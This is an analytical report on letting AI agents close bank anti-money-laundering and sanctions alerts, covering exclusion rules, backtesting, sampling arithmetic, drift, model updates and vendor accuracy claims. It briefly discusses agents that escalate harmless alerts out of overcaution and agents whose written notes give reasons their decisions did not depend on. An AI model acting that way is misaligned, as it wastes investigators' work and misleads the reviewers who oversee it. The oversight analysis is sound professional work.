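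There must also be a test that gives the same answer whoever applies it. Two analysts can disagree about whether some activity fits a customer's business, but not easily about whether the money came from the account that has paid this customer every month for a year.

An alert that passes the test still needs its own write-up. HKMA warns banks about closing alerts with pre-defined answers and generally expects evidence that someone considered the facts of each one. An agent that attached the same sentence to 5,000 closures would not meet that expectation, so each note should give the accounts, dates and amounts the agent checked.

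### Exclusion rules in practice

Some alerts need a person even when they belong to a type the agent can usually close alone. The usual exclusions are a payment to or from a high-risk country, an earlier SAR on the customer, and an open case on the customer or someone linked to them. The bank in the OCC's 2019 letter had similar limits on automatic filing.

The rules should define "high-risk country" by where the money comes from or goes, because a rule based on nationality would send every alert about an honest immigrant from one of those countries to a reviewer. They should define "linked" in terms that software can apply, such as a shared address, phone number or payee.

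Software should run the exclusions before the agent opens the file and send the alert to a person whenever a lookup fails. Otherwise, a broken connection to the SAR records would look the same as a customer having no SARs. According to HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a few banks failed to account for critical data when they changed their core systems, which can leave long gaps in monitoring.

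Exclusions also take staff time, and a bank can measure how much by replaying last year's alerts. Suppose Larkfield has 2,600 alerts a month of a type it wants to automate. Exclusions for high-risk countries remove 80, earlier SARs 120, linked cases 70 and new payees 330, which leaves the agent 2,000. The new-payee rule, which is meant for alerts like Dana Whitlock's wire to an unfamiliar company, removes more than the other three together. Before dropping it to save time, Larkfield should check how those alerts ended. If they led to reports five times as often as the rest, the rule is worth the staff time.

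### A name match with a conflicting birth date

A conflicting birth date can rule out a sanctions match, as in the example of Ivan Petrov, but only if a clerical error could not explain the difference. 4 March and 3 April 1961, for instance, may be the same date with the day and month swapped.

Ordinary code should do the comparison, since it is only arithmetic. The agent helps with unstructured information, such as a list entry whose remarks mention two possible birth years.

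An agent may close this type of sanctions match alone when the flagged person is the bank's own customer and the bank has checked their identity. It may not do so for payments to strangers, where the sender supplied the payee's details and the bank can't get the money back. Larkfield's matrix limits agents to Recommend on every sanctions match, which is right for payments but stricter than necessary for customers whose passports the bank has on file.

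The vendor Bretton advertises up to 100 percent automation of first-level sanctions reviews in *What ‘bank-grade’ agentic AI really means* (2026). Complete automation would have to include matches where the sanctions list gives no birth date, and those are the ones that need judgement.

### A repeat alert on a known salary

Marcus Bell, another invented Larkfield customer, is a nurse. His hospital pays him $4,800 at the end of each month, and within a day he sends most of it to his landlord and a joint savings account. A rule for detecting money that passes quickly through an account flags him every month, and an analyst closes each alert with the same note.

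The agent can close the next alert alone if the money came from the same hospital account, the amount is within, say, 15 percent of the usual figure, and it went on to the same two payees. The word "salary" in the payment reference is not proof, because the payer typed it. The bank also needs reason to believe the employer is genuine. A launderer can set up a company and pay himself a wage, so a company that opened in the spring and has two employees is weaker proof than a hospital with 3,000 staff.

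This is the best of the three candidates because a person has already found the explanation, the agent only confirms that it still holds, and there is another chance to correct a mistake when the alert fires again next month.

But Bell's alerts are so simple that an agent may be unnecessary. Every condition is a lookup, so Larkfield could instead adjust the monitoring rule or mute the repeat alerts. Banks already do this with what HKMA calls hibernation models and "good guy" lists, and HKMA expects them to test those too. The agent is useful in months when something needs reading, such as when the hospital merges and pays from an account in a new name.

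### A cash-deposit alert

Nothing in Whitlock's file can prove that her cash is clean, because a launderer with a catering firm could have the same file. The OCC accepted that amounts and dates can be reason enough to suspect structuring, but no pattern of amounts and dates removes the suspicion.

Cash deposit alerts, as a type, therefore don't qualify for the agent to close alone. Larkfield's matrix sets Alone as the highest tier for cash alerts of up to $50,000 on low-risk customers, but the agent has to earn that tier, and it should stay at Recommend for most of these alerts. It could move up to Alone for the small group of customers whose deposits repeat, in season and size, a pattern that an investigator looked into and explained within the past year, because the agent would then be confirming a person's finding, as with Bell's salary.

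The last column of this table uses the illustrative costs from the previous section's comparison of errors. The sampling arithmetic below explains that column.

| Alert type | What explains it | Where the fact comes from | May an agent close it alone? | Clean closures needed as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name match, conflicting birth date | The customer is somebody else | An identity document the bank has checked | Yes, for the bank's own customers | 120,000, so the proof has to come from testing the date check itself |
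| Repeat alert on a known salary | The same employer pays the same person | The bank's payment records, after one human review | Yes | 6,000 |
| Cash deposits | The business takes cash | Mostly the customer | No, except where a person recently explained the same pattern | 6,000 |

### Testing on old alerts

To prove an agent, a bank first backtests it by running it on past alerts and comparing its answers with what happened. Banking Today's *Technology Risks and Rewards from Process Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a Hong Kong bank that trained a model on a year of alerts and their outcomes, then spent six months testing it and refining it with user feedback. The model only ranked alerts by how likely they were to be real, and closing the low-risk ones automatically was still a long-term goal.

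Backtesting is harder with an agent built on a language model, because the agent may see what happened after the alert. The customer's current file may show that the bank closed the account, and a news search may return a prosecution that nobody knew about when the alert fired. The bank has to rebuild each file as it stood on the day of the alert and switch off live searches. It should also test the agent on alerts from a recent period that nobody used while writing its instructions. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not cover agents, calls this kind of check out-of-time testing.

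Suppose Larkfield replays 100,000 old alerts, of which 128 led to a SAR. That is about the same rate as at the community bank with nine reports from 7,000 alerts. The agent escalates all 128. Statistically, it could still be missing up to about 2.3 percent of such cases, or at most 1 in every 33,000 closures. The cost rule allows up to 1 in 2,000, so the agent appears to pass easily.

### Why past decisions are not the truth

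The 128 are only the cases that analysts recognised. Analysts hurry, copy old notes and accept weak explanations. A supervisory review summarised in Timothy Loh's *Guidance on combating high-end money laundering* found that Hong Kong banks had closed some alerts without sufficient justification. If Larkfield's analysts caught only half of the suspicious cases, another 128 are among the closures. An agent that judged every alert as the analysts did would wrongly close 1 in 780 and still score perfectly in the backtest.

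Scoring agents by how often they agree with analysts can even reward the worse agent. If analysts reported only 80 of 100 suspicious cases, an agent that copies them gets a perfect score despite missing 20, while an agent that catches all 100 is marked down for 20 false alarms. A project team that keeps rewriting the instructions until agreement goes up will steer the better agent towards the analysts' mistakes.

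Perelman's definition of a low-risk alert has this flaw, since the agent and the historical data may agree because both are wrong.

A bank can improve the answer key it tests the agent against. Experienced investigators can rework a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the original decisions. The bank can also add cases it learned about later from law enforcement requests or defrauded customers. Hong Kong banks have an unusually good source of such cases. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) describes a taskforce, run by the police, HKMA and banks, that shares details of accounts connected with crimes under investigation. A bank could check whether it had closed alerts on any of those accounts. Staff can also invent cases based on known laundering methods, which is the only way to test the agent on a method the bank's analysts have never caught.

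### Running beside the analysts

The next step is a parallel run, in which the agent and the analysts work the same new alerts and only the analysts' decisions count. HKMA found that some banks did this early in a deployment, and the consultancy Stout lists parallel testing as a safeguard before any live change. A parallel run exposes faults that tests on old files miss, such as a late data feed or a document the agent can't open.

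The analysts should decide before they see the agent's answer. A senior investigator then reviews every disagreement, without knowing which answer came from the agent, and a random sample of the agreements. Perelman also recommends sampling both agreements and disagreements. The agreements are easy to skip, but reviewing them is the only way to find mistakes that the agent shares with the analysts.

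A parallel run also shows whether the agent escalates too much. Sardine says that agents tend to mistake normal business for crime. For instance, an agent may flag transfers among a company's own subsidiaries as circular payments. Escalating such alerts is safe but doesn't save analysts any work.

A parallel run is too small to measure rare errors. Three months at 2,000 alerts a month is 6,000 alerts, and at Larkfield's rate about eight of them would deserve a SAR. Even if the agent caught all eight, it could still miss almost a third of such cases in the long run.

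### Releasing a little at a time

Hong Kong banks have introduced automatic decisions gradually, though with scoring models instead of agents. HKMA's *AML/CFT Regtech* (2023) describes one bank that planned to add machine learning to its fraud monitoring product by product, beginning with credit cards because it had suitable data for them. Another bank combined a model's score with the output of its older rules to decide whether to block a payment, hold it for review or release it. It let about 20 percent of its low-risk alerts through automatically.

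The closest public example to automatic closure comes from a bank in HKMA's 2024 paper. Its model gave each monitoring alert a second risk score. Analysts reviewed the high-risk alerts, and the system discounted the low-risk ones, subject to sample checks. The bank tracked the percentage that the system discounted wrongly, but HKMA does not publish it.

Larkfield might begin with the salary alerts and let the agent close a random tenth of them, about 200 a month, while analysts read every closure within two days. If the team picked the easiest tenth instead, it would learn little about how the agent handles the rest.

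### How many clean closures are enough?

Once the agent closes alerts at full volume, people read only a sample. If they check 300 random closures and find no missed case, the agent may still have missed cases among the closures they didn't check.

If a share *r* of the agent's closures are wrong, the chance that one random closure is sound is 1 − *r*, and the chance that *n* of them are all sound is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The bank wants the largest *r* that could still plausibly produce a clean sample. By convention, "plausibly" means at least a 5 percent chance, so the bank solves (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *r*, the solution is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound on *r*.

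With 300 clean samples the bound is 1 percent. Among 100,000 closures, the agent could have missed 1,000 cases.

| Random closures checked, none wrong | Highest plausible error rate | Missed cases possible among 100,000 closures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50 |

Showing that an agent meets the cost rule's ceiling of 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, therefore takes about 6,000 clean samples. For sanctions matches, where the same rule sets a ceiling of 1 in 40,000, it would take 120,000, more than the total number of closures in the example. Sampling therefore can't prove an agent fit to close those matches. The bank has to rely instead on a date check simple enough to test exhaustively, for example by running it on thousands of invented matches with known answers.

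At $25 each, 6,000 reviews cost $150,000, which is cheap compared with the $2.5 million it would cost to review all 100,000 closures. Larkfield's agent closes only 2,000 alerts a month, so a sample of 6,000 would include every closure for three months.

Smaller banks can therefore sensibly collect the 6,000 while a queue is at Recommend, since analysts already review every proposed closure and three months of that work can supply enough. But analysts who see a recommendation tend to accept it, so some of the 6,000 should also go to a second reviewer who sees only the alert. If those reviewers find cases the analysts wrongly agreed to close, the whole count is suspect.

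Several things make the real requirement higher than 6,000:

- If reviewers themselves catch only four in five missed cases, the bank needs 7,500 clean samples.
- If the sample contains one missed case, the bank needs about 9,500 in total to support the same ceiling.
- A bank that fails a sample, throws it away and draws a new one is cheating, perhaps without knowing it. An agent exactly at the ceiling has a 5 percent chance of passing once and a 23 percent chance of passing at least one of five attempts.

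A good agent can also fail the test. One that wrongly closes only 1 alert in 10,000, a fifth of the allowed rate, has only about a 55 percent chance of getting through 6,000 samples with no missed cases. The bank should decide before testing what it will do after one missed case, because everyone will have a reason to call the first one an exception.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose 1 closure in 20 involves a new customer, and the agent wrongly closes 1 in 250 of those and none of the others. Its overall error rate is 1 in 5,000, well under the ceiling, but its rate for new customers is eight times the ceiling. A random sample of 6,000 closures would include about 300 for new customers, and there is a 30 percent chance that none of those would be wrong. Larkfield should sample such groups more heavily, or keep the agent from closing their alerts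 alone until it has.

Regulators publish no benchmark error rate or minimum sample size, according to Berkovic's *AML Quality Assurance*, an article from the vendor Sphinx. A bank may choose a sample of 300, but it should then record that it accepts a possible 1 percent error rate.

Banks already use similar methods on their monitoring rules. Sphinx's *AML Model Validation Requirements* describes below-the-line testing, in which a bank lowers a rule's threshold, replays old transactions and reviews a sample of the extra alerts that would have fired. Sampling an agent's closures also checks for missed suspicious activity, but only among alerts that reached the agent, so it can't find alerts that the system never produced. Berkovic reports that FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026 in a case where a control gap had caused about two years of missed alerts.

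### Moving a queue up or down

The person who owns a queue should not approve its promotion, since the owner gains most from the saved work. One bank that HKMA praised sends changes to its monitoring system to a committee from compliance, technology, operations and the business, and records the committee's discussions and the reasons for its decisions. At Larkfield, the head of monitoring would apply, a validator from outside that team would check the samples and try to make the agent fail, and a similar committee would decide. The validator needs enough standing to say no. The Federal Reserve's guidance calls this kind of review effective challenge, and its definition covers independence, expertise and influence.

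Demoting a queue to Recommend should not need committee approval. Whoever spots the problem tells the queue's owner, who demotes it the same day and discusses the cause afterwards. These are illustrative triggers for Larkfield.

| What happens | What Larkfield does |
|---|---|
| The agent closes an alert that an exclusion rule covered | Returns the queue to Recommend and re-checks every closure since the last software change |
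| A sample contains a missed case | Returns the queue to Recommend while investigators find the cause and look for similar closures |
| The share of alerts that the agent closes moves by five points in a month | Has analysts read every closure until someone explains the change |
| The number of alerts jumps or drops by a quarter | Checks the data feeds, then the customers behind the change |
| The police ask about a customer whose alert the agent closed in the past 90 days | Has an investigator reread the closure and count it as missed if the evidence was there |
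| Nobody carries out the monthly sample | Returns the queue to Recommend until somebody does |

Some triggers have to come from outside the sample, because a monthly sample is slow to reveal gradual decline (drift). If Larkfield checks 300 closures a month and the agent's error rate jumps to 1 in 100, the next sample has a 95 percent chance of containing a missed case. If the rate creeps up to 1 in 1,000, twice the ceiling, the chance is only 26 percent. A change in the share of alerts the agent closes may show up sooner, but it may also reflect seasonal changes in alerts.

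HKMA found that banks usually reviewed their monitoring systems every 12 to 24 months, and that some also reviewed them after a surge in alerts, a new product or a new laundering method. These extra reviews are even more important for an agent because, where a scoring model only gives a new pattern a number, an agent may write a persuasive explanation of why the pattern is normal.

### When the model or the prompt changes

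Six thousand clean closures are evidence about the system that made them. If the vendor swaps the underlying language model or the bank rewrites the instructions, that evidence no longer describes the system in use. Even a small edit, such as an instruction to write shorter notes, may lead the agent to skip a search.

Bretton says banks need to re-run a fixed set of cases with known answers (regression testing) whenever the foundation model under an agent changes. That is a minimum, because the set covers only problems somebody has already thought of.

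Collecting a full new sample for every version isn't realistic either. At 300 samples a month, Larkfield needs 20 months to reach 6,000, and language models rarely go that long without a new version. It takes less work to run the old and new versions on the same recent alerts and have people review only those that the new version closes and the old one didn't. Suppose there are 400 of these among 50,000 alerts. Any case the new version misses must be among those 400 or among the alerts both versions closed, which the earlier samples already cover. If the 400 closures are sound, most of the earlier proof still applies.

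A language model can give different answers to the same alert on different days, so the comparison should run each alert through each version several times. If there are thousands of differences between versions, the bank should treat the new version as a new agent, return the queue to Recommend and begin again.

All this depends on knowing which version of the model closed each alert. Chartis Research, again writing with Silent Eight, wants each alert decision to be traceable to the exact model version and the standards it applied. Banking Today suggests that vendor contracts include a right to return to an earlier version. It proposes this as a way to deal with reported bias, but the right would help just as much after a bad update. Without it, a bank may find that the system it tested has changed overnight and that it can't get the old one back.

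### Offenders who learn what gets closed

The sampling arithmetic assumes that next month's alerts will resemble last month's, but criminals have a reason to change what they do. A fixed auto-close type describes activity that no person will review. Offenders can learn parts of that description by noticing which payments lead to questions, and employees can sell it. In its 2026 paper, HKMA calls static rules increasingly insufficient against threats that adapt, and an auto-close type is a static rule that an agent applies.

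A clean sample from June therefore can't show that the type is still safe in October if somebody discovered it in August. The best remedy is for Larkfield to send a random share of eligible alerts to an analyst before the agent closes them, so that no behaviour guarantees a closure. If it diverts its 300 a month from 2,000, an offender whose activity raises ten alerts has an 80 percent chance that a person reads at least one. At a large bank that diverts 6,000 out of 100,000, the chance is 46 percent. The diverted alerts can also serve as the monthly sample, provided the agent first records what it would have done.

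An offender who has studied an alert type will have made the alert look ordinary, so an analyst who reads a diverted one may miss what is wrong with it. The bank should therefore change the type as well. Each type can have an expiry date, after which its owner must justify it again with recent evidence. Once or twice a year, staff can play the offender and try to design activity whose alerts the agent would close. This would be a good use of the annual scenario testing that HKMA asks banks to do on their AI. Access to the exact limits should be as restricted as access to SARs, including at the vendor.

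Secrecy and randomness mean that honest customers can't find out why one month's salary led to a phone call and the next did not. That seems acceptable for alerts that usually involve no contact with the customer.

### Alerts that look harmless one at a time

Suppose 40 Larkfield customers each receive one modest payment that triggers an alert. Each payment has a plausible explanation, and the agent closes all 40 alerts correctly by its own test. But all 40 customers gave the same phone number when they opened their accounts. An agent that reads one alert at a time cannot find this link. A reviewer who samples closures one at a time cannot find it either, and would mark all 40 as sound.

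Human analysts miss such patterns too, especially when the 40 alerts go to different people. But an analyst who handled several might remember the number, and an agent with no memory between cases won't.

Larkfield's simplest remedy is to let the agent close two alerts on each customer and send the third to an analyst, who reads all three together before the count starts again. Bell's monthly salary alerts would then reach a person four times a year instead of twelve. It also helps if the analyst can see the whole account. Fintech News Hong Kong describes a bank that scores its alerts, then uses a separate model to combine each customer's behaviour and context into a continually updated rating from 0 to 1.

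A bank has to search across customers to find the shared phone number. HKMA reports that some Hong Kong banks investigate unusual transactions with network analytics, software that maps connections between accounts. Banks that close alerts automatically should also run it on the closed alerts, perhaps weekly, to find any that share a payee, address, phone number or device. Sardine sells an agent for a similar job. It searches for businesses linked by shared identifiers and summarises the clusters.

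Most clusters will be innocent, because students share halls of residence and small firms share accountants. A person should therefore judge each cluster, and the bank should expect this to take up some of the saved hours. If the system deletes closed alerts or marks the customer as cleared, the 40 payments disappear from the data the search needs to connect them.

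## How accurate are agents at this work?

A bank eventually has to measure an agent on the bank's own alerts, but it can start with public tests and other banks' reported results. The most useful figures separate missed cases from needless escalations, though few published figures do. A bank that wants an agent to close alerts alone needs to know how many real cases the agent would miss. If the agent will only escalate, needless escalations matter more because they fill the investigators' queue.

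### Fourteen models on 79 alerts

The newest test comes from Bretton AI, the vendor that advertises up to 100 percent automation of first-level sanctions reviews. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reported on 3 December that the company had tested 14 leading models on first-level money laundering alerts, using 79 cases. A model passed a case only if it correctly decided whether to escalate it and wrote an accurate, defensible record.

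Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 43 percent, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (40), Claude Opus 5.5 (37), GPT-6 Astra (34) and GPT-6.1 Sol (33). With only 79 cases, a score near 40 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the order of these five is unreliable.

Across all the models, decisions matched those of human analysts in 65 percent of attempts, but only 28 percent of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. The remaining 37 percent failed because the model reached the analysts' decision but wrote a deficient record. A reviewer can fix the record when the agent only recommends a decision, but nobody does when the agent closes cases on its own, and the bank would have thousands of closures it can't defend to an examiner.

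Agreeing with analysts 65 percent of the time is also poor. If half the cases needed escalating, a coin toss would match their decisions 50 percent of the time. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70 percent of the wrong decisions were errors of judgement rather than data, which connecting the agent to more account records would not fix. Will Lawrence, Bretton AI's chief executive, told Randall that models "can identify warning signs and still reach the wrong conclusion".

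The average pass rate fell to 13 percent on cases with ten or more counterparties, the people or companies on the other side of the customer's payments. Software can count counterparties, so a bank can set a rule that sends these alerts to an analyst. Every model failed the same 24 of the 79 cases, so even a bank that picked the best model for each alert would have failed 30 percent of them.

Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity. This is weaker evidence against auto-close than it seems, because the count depends on the mix of cases. If 60 of the 79 alerts needed escalating, a model had about three times as many chances to miss a necessary escalation as to make an unnecessary one. A bank would want to know what share of suspicious alerts each model closed, but that figure is not in Randall's article.

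The answer key consists of analysts' decisions, and two analysts will often disagree about a hard alert. Unless a second group of analysts works the same 79 cases and is scored the same way, nobody can say how far 43 percent is from human performance. Bretton AI also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells banks a service that it presents as better than an off-the-shelf model.

### Cove Labs' risk ratings

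Cove Labs, an AI evaluation company, ran 342 evaluations of four leading models between January and April 2026 in a test called FinCrimeBench, according to Fintech Brain Food's *The Benchmark Will Eat Finance*. Experts wrote the 110 scenarios and the answer keys, drawing on guidance from bodies such as the OCC and FinCEN. Testing all four models on every scenario would have taken 440 evaluations, so it seems that not every model faced every scenario.

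O'Donoghue reports in *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* that even the best model tested got one risk rating in three wrong. The models had to spot possible financial crime and recommend the right next steps.

That figure isn't enough to decide what agents can do alone at any tier, because it combines ratings that were too high with ratings that were too low. A model that erred only by rating too high would waste investigators' time but would be fairly safe to let close alerts. It would get the same score as a model that made as many errors by rating too low, which would let criminals through.

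According to Fintech Brain Food, Cove Labs sets the bar for using automation in fraud work at more than 90 percent of risk ratings correct, and treats this as the industry standard. Using the same bar for every tier doesn't make much sense. Ninety percent may be more than a bank needs from an agent that only prepares files for an analyst to judge, but it is far too low for an agent that closes alerts alone if the bank can tolerate only one wrong closure in 2,000, as in the earlier cost example.

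### What evidence and checks add

Banks usually buy a system that gives a model records and policies and checks what it writes, rather than the model alone. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* measures how much those additions help, and it is the only one of the three tests that reports both false positives and false negatives.

In the full system, software first collects a small set of evidence for each alert, including the customer's profile, the relevant transactions, the bank's policy and similar past cases. The model must cite this evidence for each claim. A checker looks for citations that don't exist and for amounts or dates that don't match, and sends faulty drafts back to the model.

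The last step is a counterfactual check. The system changes one important fact, or removes evidence the model relied on, and runs the alert again. If the model labels an alert suspicious because of a payment to a risky company, removing that payment should change its answer or at least its reasons.

The table converts the paper's results into errors per 100 truly suspicious alerts.

| Method | Suspicious alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
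|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | 22 | 355 |
| Machine learning on account features | 34 | 91 |
| Machine learning on the network of transactions | 29 | 83 |
| Language model alone | 40 | 134 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 27 | 76 |
| Language model with evidence and counterfactual checks | 25 | 67 |

Retrieved evidence cut missed cases from 40 to 27, and the counterfactual checks cut them by only two more. The retrieved material included policy and past cases, which show a model how to judge an alert as well as what happened, so this result need not conflict with Bretton AI's finding that most errors were errors of judgement.

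The full system escalated far fewer harmless alerts than the rules did, but it missed slightly more suspicious ones. A bank could reasonably use it to recommend outcomes or rank a queue, but should not let it close a mixed queue alone, because it would wrongly close one suspicious alert in four.

The checks improved the written notes more than the decisions. The model alone invented or misquoted policy in 14 percent of its output and got numbers wrong in 11 percent. The full system cut those rates to 2 and 3 percent. When researchers removed a key piece of evidence, the full system adjusted its reasoning correctly 76 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model alone. So in about a quarter of these tests, the full system's notes probably gave a reason that its answer did not depend on.

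All these results come from synthetic data, mainly a public set of 20,000 alerts that other researchers generated from the confidential records of Spar Nord, a Danish bank. The paper describes its language models only as one large and one smaller, so readers can't tell how a current model would perform. The researchers themselves think the gains may not carry over to a real bank, and recommend a trial on the bank's own past alerts, then deployment with human approval.

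They also suggest saving money by running the full set of checks only on the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts. That is sensible if people review the rest, but at a bank with auto-close, the agent would close the low-risk alerts alone, and those alerts would get the fewest checks.

### First National Bank of Omaha

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), which has $34.6 billion in assets, is one of the few banks to share results publicly under its own name. It uses two agents from Nasdaq Verafin, one for sanctions alerts and the other for enhanced due diligence, the closer checks that banks make on higher-risk customers. Together they halved the time staff spend on this work, according to the vendor's case study, *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*. Crosman reported the same figure from the bank.

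That figure measures speed. An agent that collects the wrong records saves the analyst as much time as one that collects the right records equally fast, at least until someone finds the mistake.

Nasdaq Verafin's product page, *Agentic AI Workforce*, describes a due diligence agent that produces recommendations for a person to review, which puts it at the Recommend level of the matrix. For other work, customers can opt for "auto-dispositioning", in which an agent clears or escalates an alert without a person. According to the page, the sanctions agent makes recommendations and leaves analysts in control. FNBO's sanctions agent most likely runs at Recommend too, because FNBO advertises faster reviews, and a bank that had switched on automatic clearing would probably advertise how many alerts its staff no longer see.

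The only accuracy figure comes from David Dawson, who runs FNBO's anti-money-laundering programme. The product page quotes him as saying that in quality checks the agents "identify 100% of cases requiring further review". Missed cases are the right error to measure, but Dawson doesn't say how many such cases the checks contained. If there were 30, an agent that misses nearly one in ten could still have caught them all.

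FNBO also uses a tool from another vendor, Pindrop, to help its analysts with fraud cases. Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO’s Fraud Case Investigation* gives separate figures for speed and accuracy, with investigations 35 to 40 percent faster and analysts 50 percent more accurate. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret. If it refers to the share of cases that analysts got right, that share can have been at most 67 percent before, because otherwise it would now exceed 100 percent. Pindrop may instead mean that errors fell by half, which would be a much smaller change for a team that already made few errors.

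### What the vendors' percentages measure

The largest numbers in this market are for reductions in human work. Nasdaq Verafin claims on its product page that its sanctions agent can cut review work by up to 90 percent. The customers it quotes there and in its case study, FNBO and a credit union with $20 billion in assets, both report cutting time, rather than work, by about 50 percent.

In its May 2026 blog post *Agentic AI*, Nasdaq Verafin claims 40 percent fewer alerts for people to review, but only for one type of alert. These alerts are about payments in which a business pulls money from somebody else's account through ACH, the US network for bank transfers. Criminals who have stolen account details can start such payments, which look much like real bills. Nasdaq Verafin does not give the share of cleared alerts that turned out to be fraud. A bank could find out, since the victim of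 a fraudulent debit usually complains. But the vendor's money laundering agent starts with cash structuring, where a bank would rarely hear of a mistake.

Unit21's figures come from *Agentic AI for AML Compliance* (Perelman, 2026), which reports that the crypto company Nexo automated 57 percent of its alert reviews and cut false positives by 93 percent. If 950 of every 1,000 alerts were harmless and an agent closed 570 of those, the number of harmless alerts reaching analysts would fall by only 60 percent. In that case, Nexo must also have changed something else, perhaps the rules that raise the alerts, or Unit21 must be counting something else.

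The word "automated" is also unclear. Perelman describes an agent that handles routine alerts autonomously, then adds that an analyst reviews and approves the outcome. On her three-level scale, the analyst decides everything at Level 1, and the agent handles routine cases alone at Level 2. She says most systems in use are at Level 1 or early Level 2, so many of the 213,000 alerts that Unit21's agents process each month probably still end with a person's decision.

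The reported accuracy of above 99 percent over more than 125,000 alerts is hard to interpret because Unit21 does not define accuracy. At one community bank, where 1 alert in 780 led to a suspicious activity report, an agent that closed every alert without reading it would be right 99.87 percent of the time.

Castellum.AI makes the boldest claim about decisions. *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%* (Cross, 2026) reports the company's claim that its Arbiter agent resolves up to 95 percent of alerts without sending them to an analyst first, and cuts review time by 83 percent. The alerts come from screening customers against sanctions lists, lists of public officials, including politicians, and negative press coverage. The two figures are consistent. If the remaining 5 percent of alerts take 17 percent of the original time, each takes a little over three times as long as the average alert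 did, as one would expect of the hard ones.

Both numbers come from Castellum.AI's own testing. Cross warns that an agent may do worse on a bank's old and inconsistent records than on clean data, and advises banks to test the rate themselves. Neither number measures missed cases. Since nearly all screening alerts are false matches, an agent that clears 95 percent of them may be right every time, or may have cleared a few true matches that nobody will review.

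Bretton AI reports that escalations from first-level to enhanced review fell by about 95 percent at one fintech client. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the earlier escalations were justified. If 1 in 50 was, the client may still be escalating every real case. If 1 in 10 was, at least half of the real cases are no longer escalated.

In a product update, Bretton AI told customers that screening would now leave "fewer alerts that need escalation cleared automatically", which implies that earlier versions had cleared some. Public evidence of missed cases in live systems is rare, and it would be worth asking any vendor how many alerts that need escalation its system clears automatically.

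The anti-money-laundering agent that the banking software company FIS is building with Anthropic will leave final decisions to investigators, according to A-Team Insight.

| Figure | Who reports it | What it measures | Likely tier | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNBO: 50 percent less time | The bank and Nasdaq Verafin | Speed | Recommend | None in quality checks of unstated size |
| At least 40 percent fewer ACH alerts for people | Nasdaq Verafin | Workload, for one alert type | Alone, for the alerts it clears | No figure |
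| Nexo: 57 percent of reviews automated | Unit21 | Workload | Unclear | No figure |
| More than 99 percent accuracy | Unit21 | Undefined | Mixed | No figure, and the score could hide many |
| Up to 95 percent of alerts resolved | Castellum.AI | Workload | Alone | No figure |
| 95 percent fewer escalations | Bretton AI | Workload for senior analysts | Unclear | No figure |

### How many institutions use agents

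The best adoption numbers are from Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025), a survey of 125 institutions. Traditional banks made up 44 percent of the sample, with the rest split evenly between digital banks and mutuals such as credit unions. The report's cover links to the vendor Hawk AI.

Agents were most common in investigations, where 21 percent of respondents used them, compared with 17 percent in fraud prevention, 14 percent in sanctions screening, 11 percent in transaction monitoring and 4 percent in regulatory reporting. In most of these areas, at least 59 percent used older machine learning. The survey did not cover what the agents were allowed to decide, and 48 percent of the institutions described their overall use of AI as still at the testing stage. So at most 11 percent let agents close monitoring alerts alone in 2025.

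Adoption has probably grown since. Unit21 counted 62 institutions running its agents in April 2026, and Nasdaq Verafin claims on its product page that more than 650 are seeing results. In the survey, 84 percent of respondents planned to spend more on agents within two to three years. Sixty percent ranked failure to meet regulatory and audit requirements as the top risk of agents, while declining accuracy over time was mostly ranked fourth.

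### How a weak agent can run a clean queue

An agent could fail most of Bretton AI's cases and still run an auto-close queue for years without a known mistake, partly because the work differs. Marcus Bell's monthly salary alert takes only a few lookups. Bretton AI's cases required the agent to judge whether activity was suspicious, sometimes across ten or more counterparties. An exclusion rule would have sent many of those cases to a person before they reached the agent.

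The other reason is that suspicious alerts are rare. Suppose an agent correctly judges 65 percent of suspicious alerts and 65 percent of harmless ones, and it reviews 100,000 alerts from each of three invented queues.

| Queue | Suspicious alerts | Missed | Wrong closures | If it closed every alert unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that analysts have already picked out as odd | 5,000 | 1,750 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 20 |
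| A mixed queue, like the community bank's | 128 | 45 | 1 in 1,450 | 1 in 780 |
| A narrow type that is nearly always harmless | 20 | 7 | 1 in 9,300 | 1 in 5,000 |

The agent misses 35 percent of the suspicious alerts in every row. In the narrow queue it still stays well under a ceiling of one wrong closure in 2,000, but an agent that read nothing would too. The bank would notice that the agent was escalating about 35,000 harmless alerts and might adjust it to escalate less. That would make the queue look even better, but the agent would probably miss more suspicious alerts.

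An agent's clean record in a narrow queue is good evidence that the bank chose the queue well, but it doesn't show that the agent can recognise laundering or support moving it to a harder queue. Similarly, a benchmark score of 43 percent doesn't show that the agent would fail on salary alerts, because a test made of hard cases is a poor guide to performance on easy ones.

Neither result shows whether the agent would notice the rare salary alert in which the employer is a front. A bank can test this with the invented cases it adds to its backtests, provided its analysts work the same cases. An agent that catches 15 of 20 may look poor on its own, but it has done better than the analysts if they catch 12.

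## Does an escalation-only design only move the bottleneck?

A bank that doubts its agent can recognise a rare bad alert may forbid it to close any alerts. If an analyst has to approve each outcome under this escalation-only design, the bank can process only as many alerts as its analysts can read, however fast the agent works. An over-cautious agent makes this worse by sending harmless alerts to investigators, who spend hours on a case where an analyst spends minutes. This shortens the first-level queue but lengthens the second-level one.

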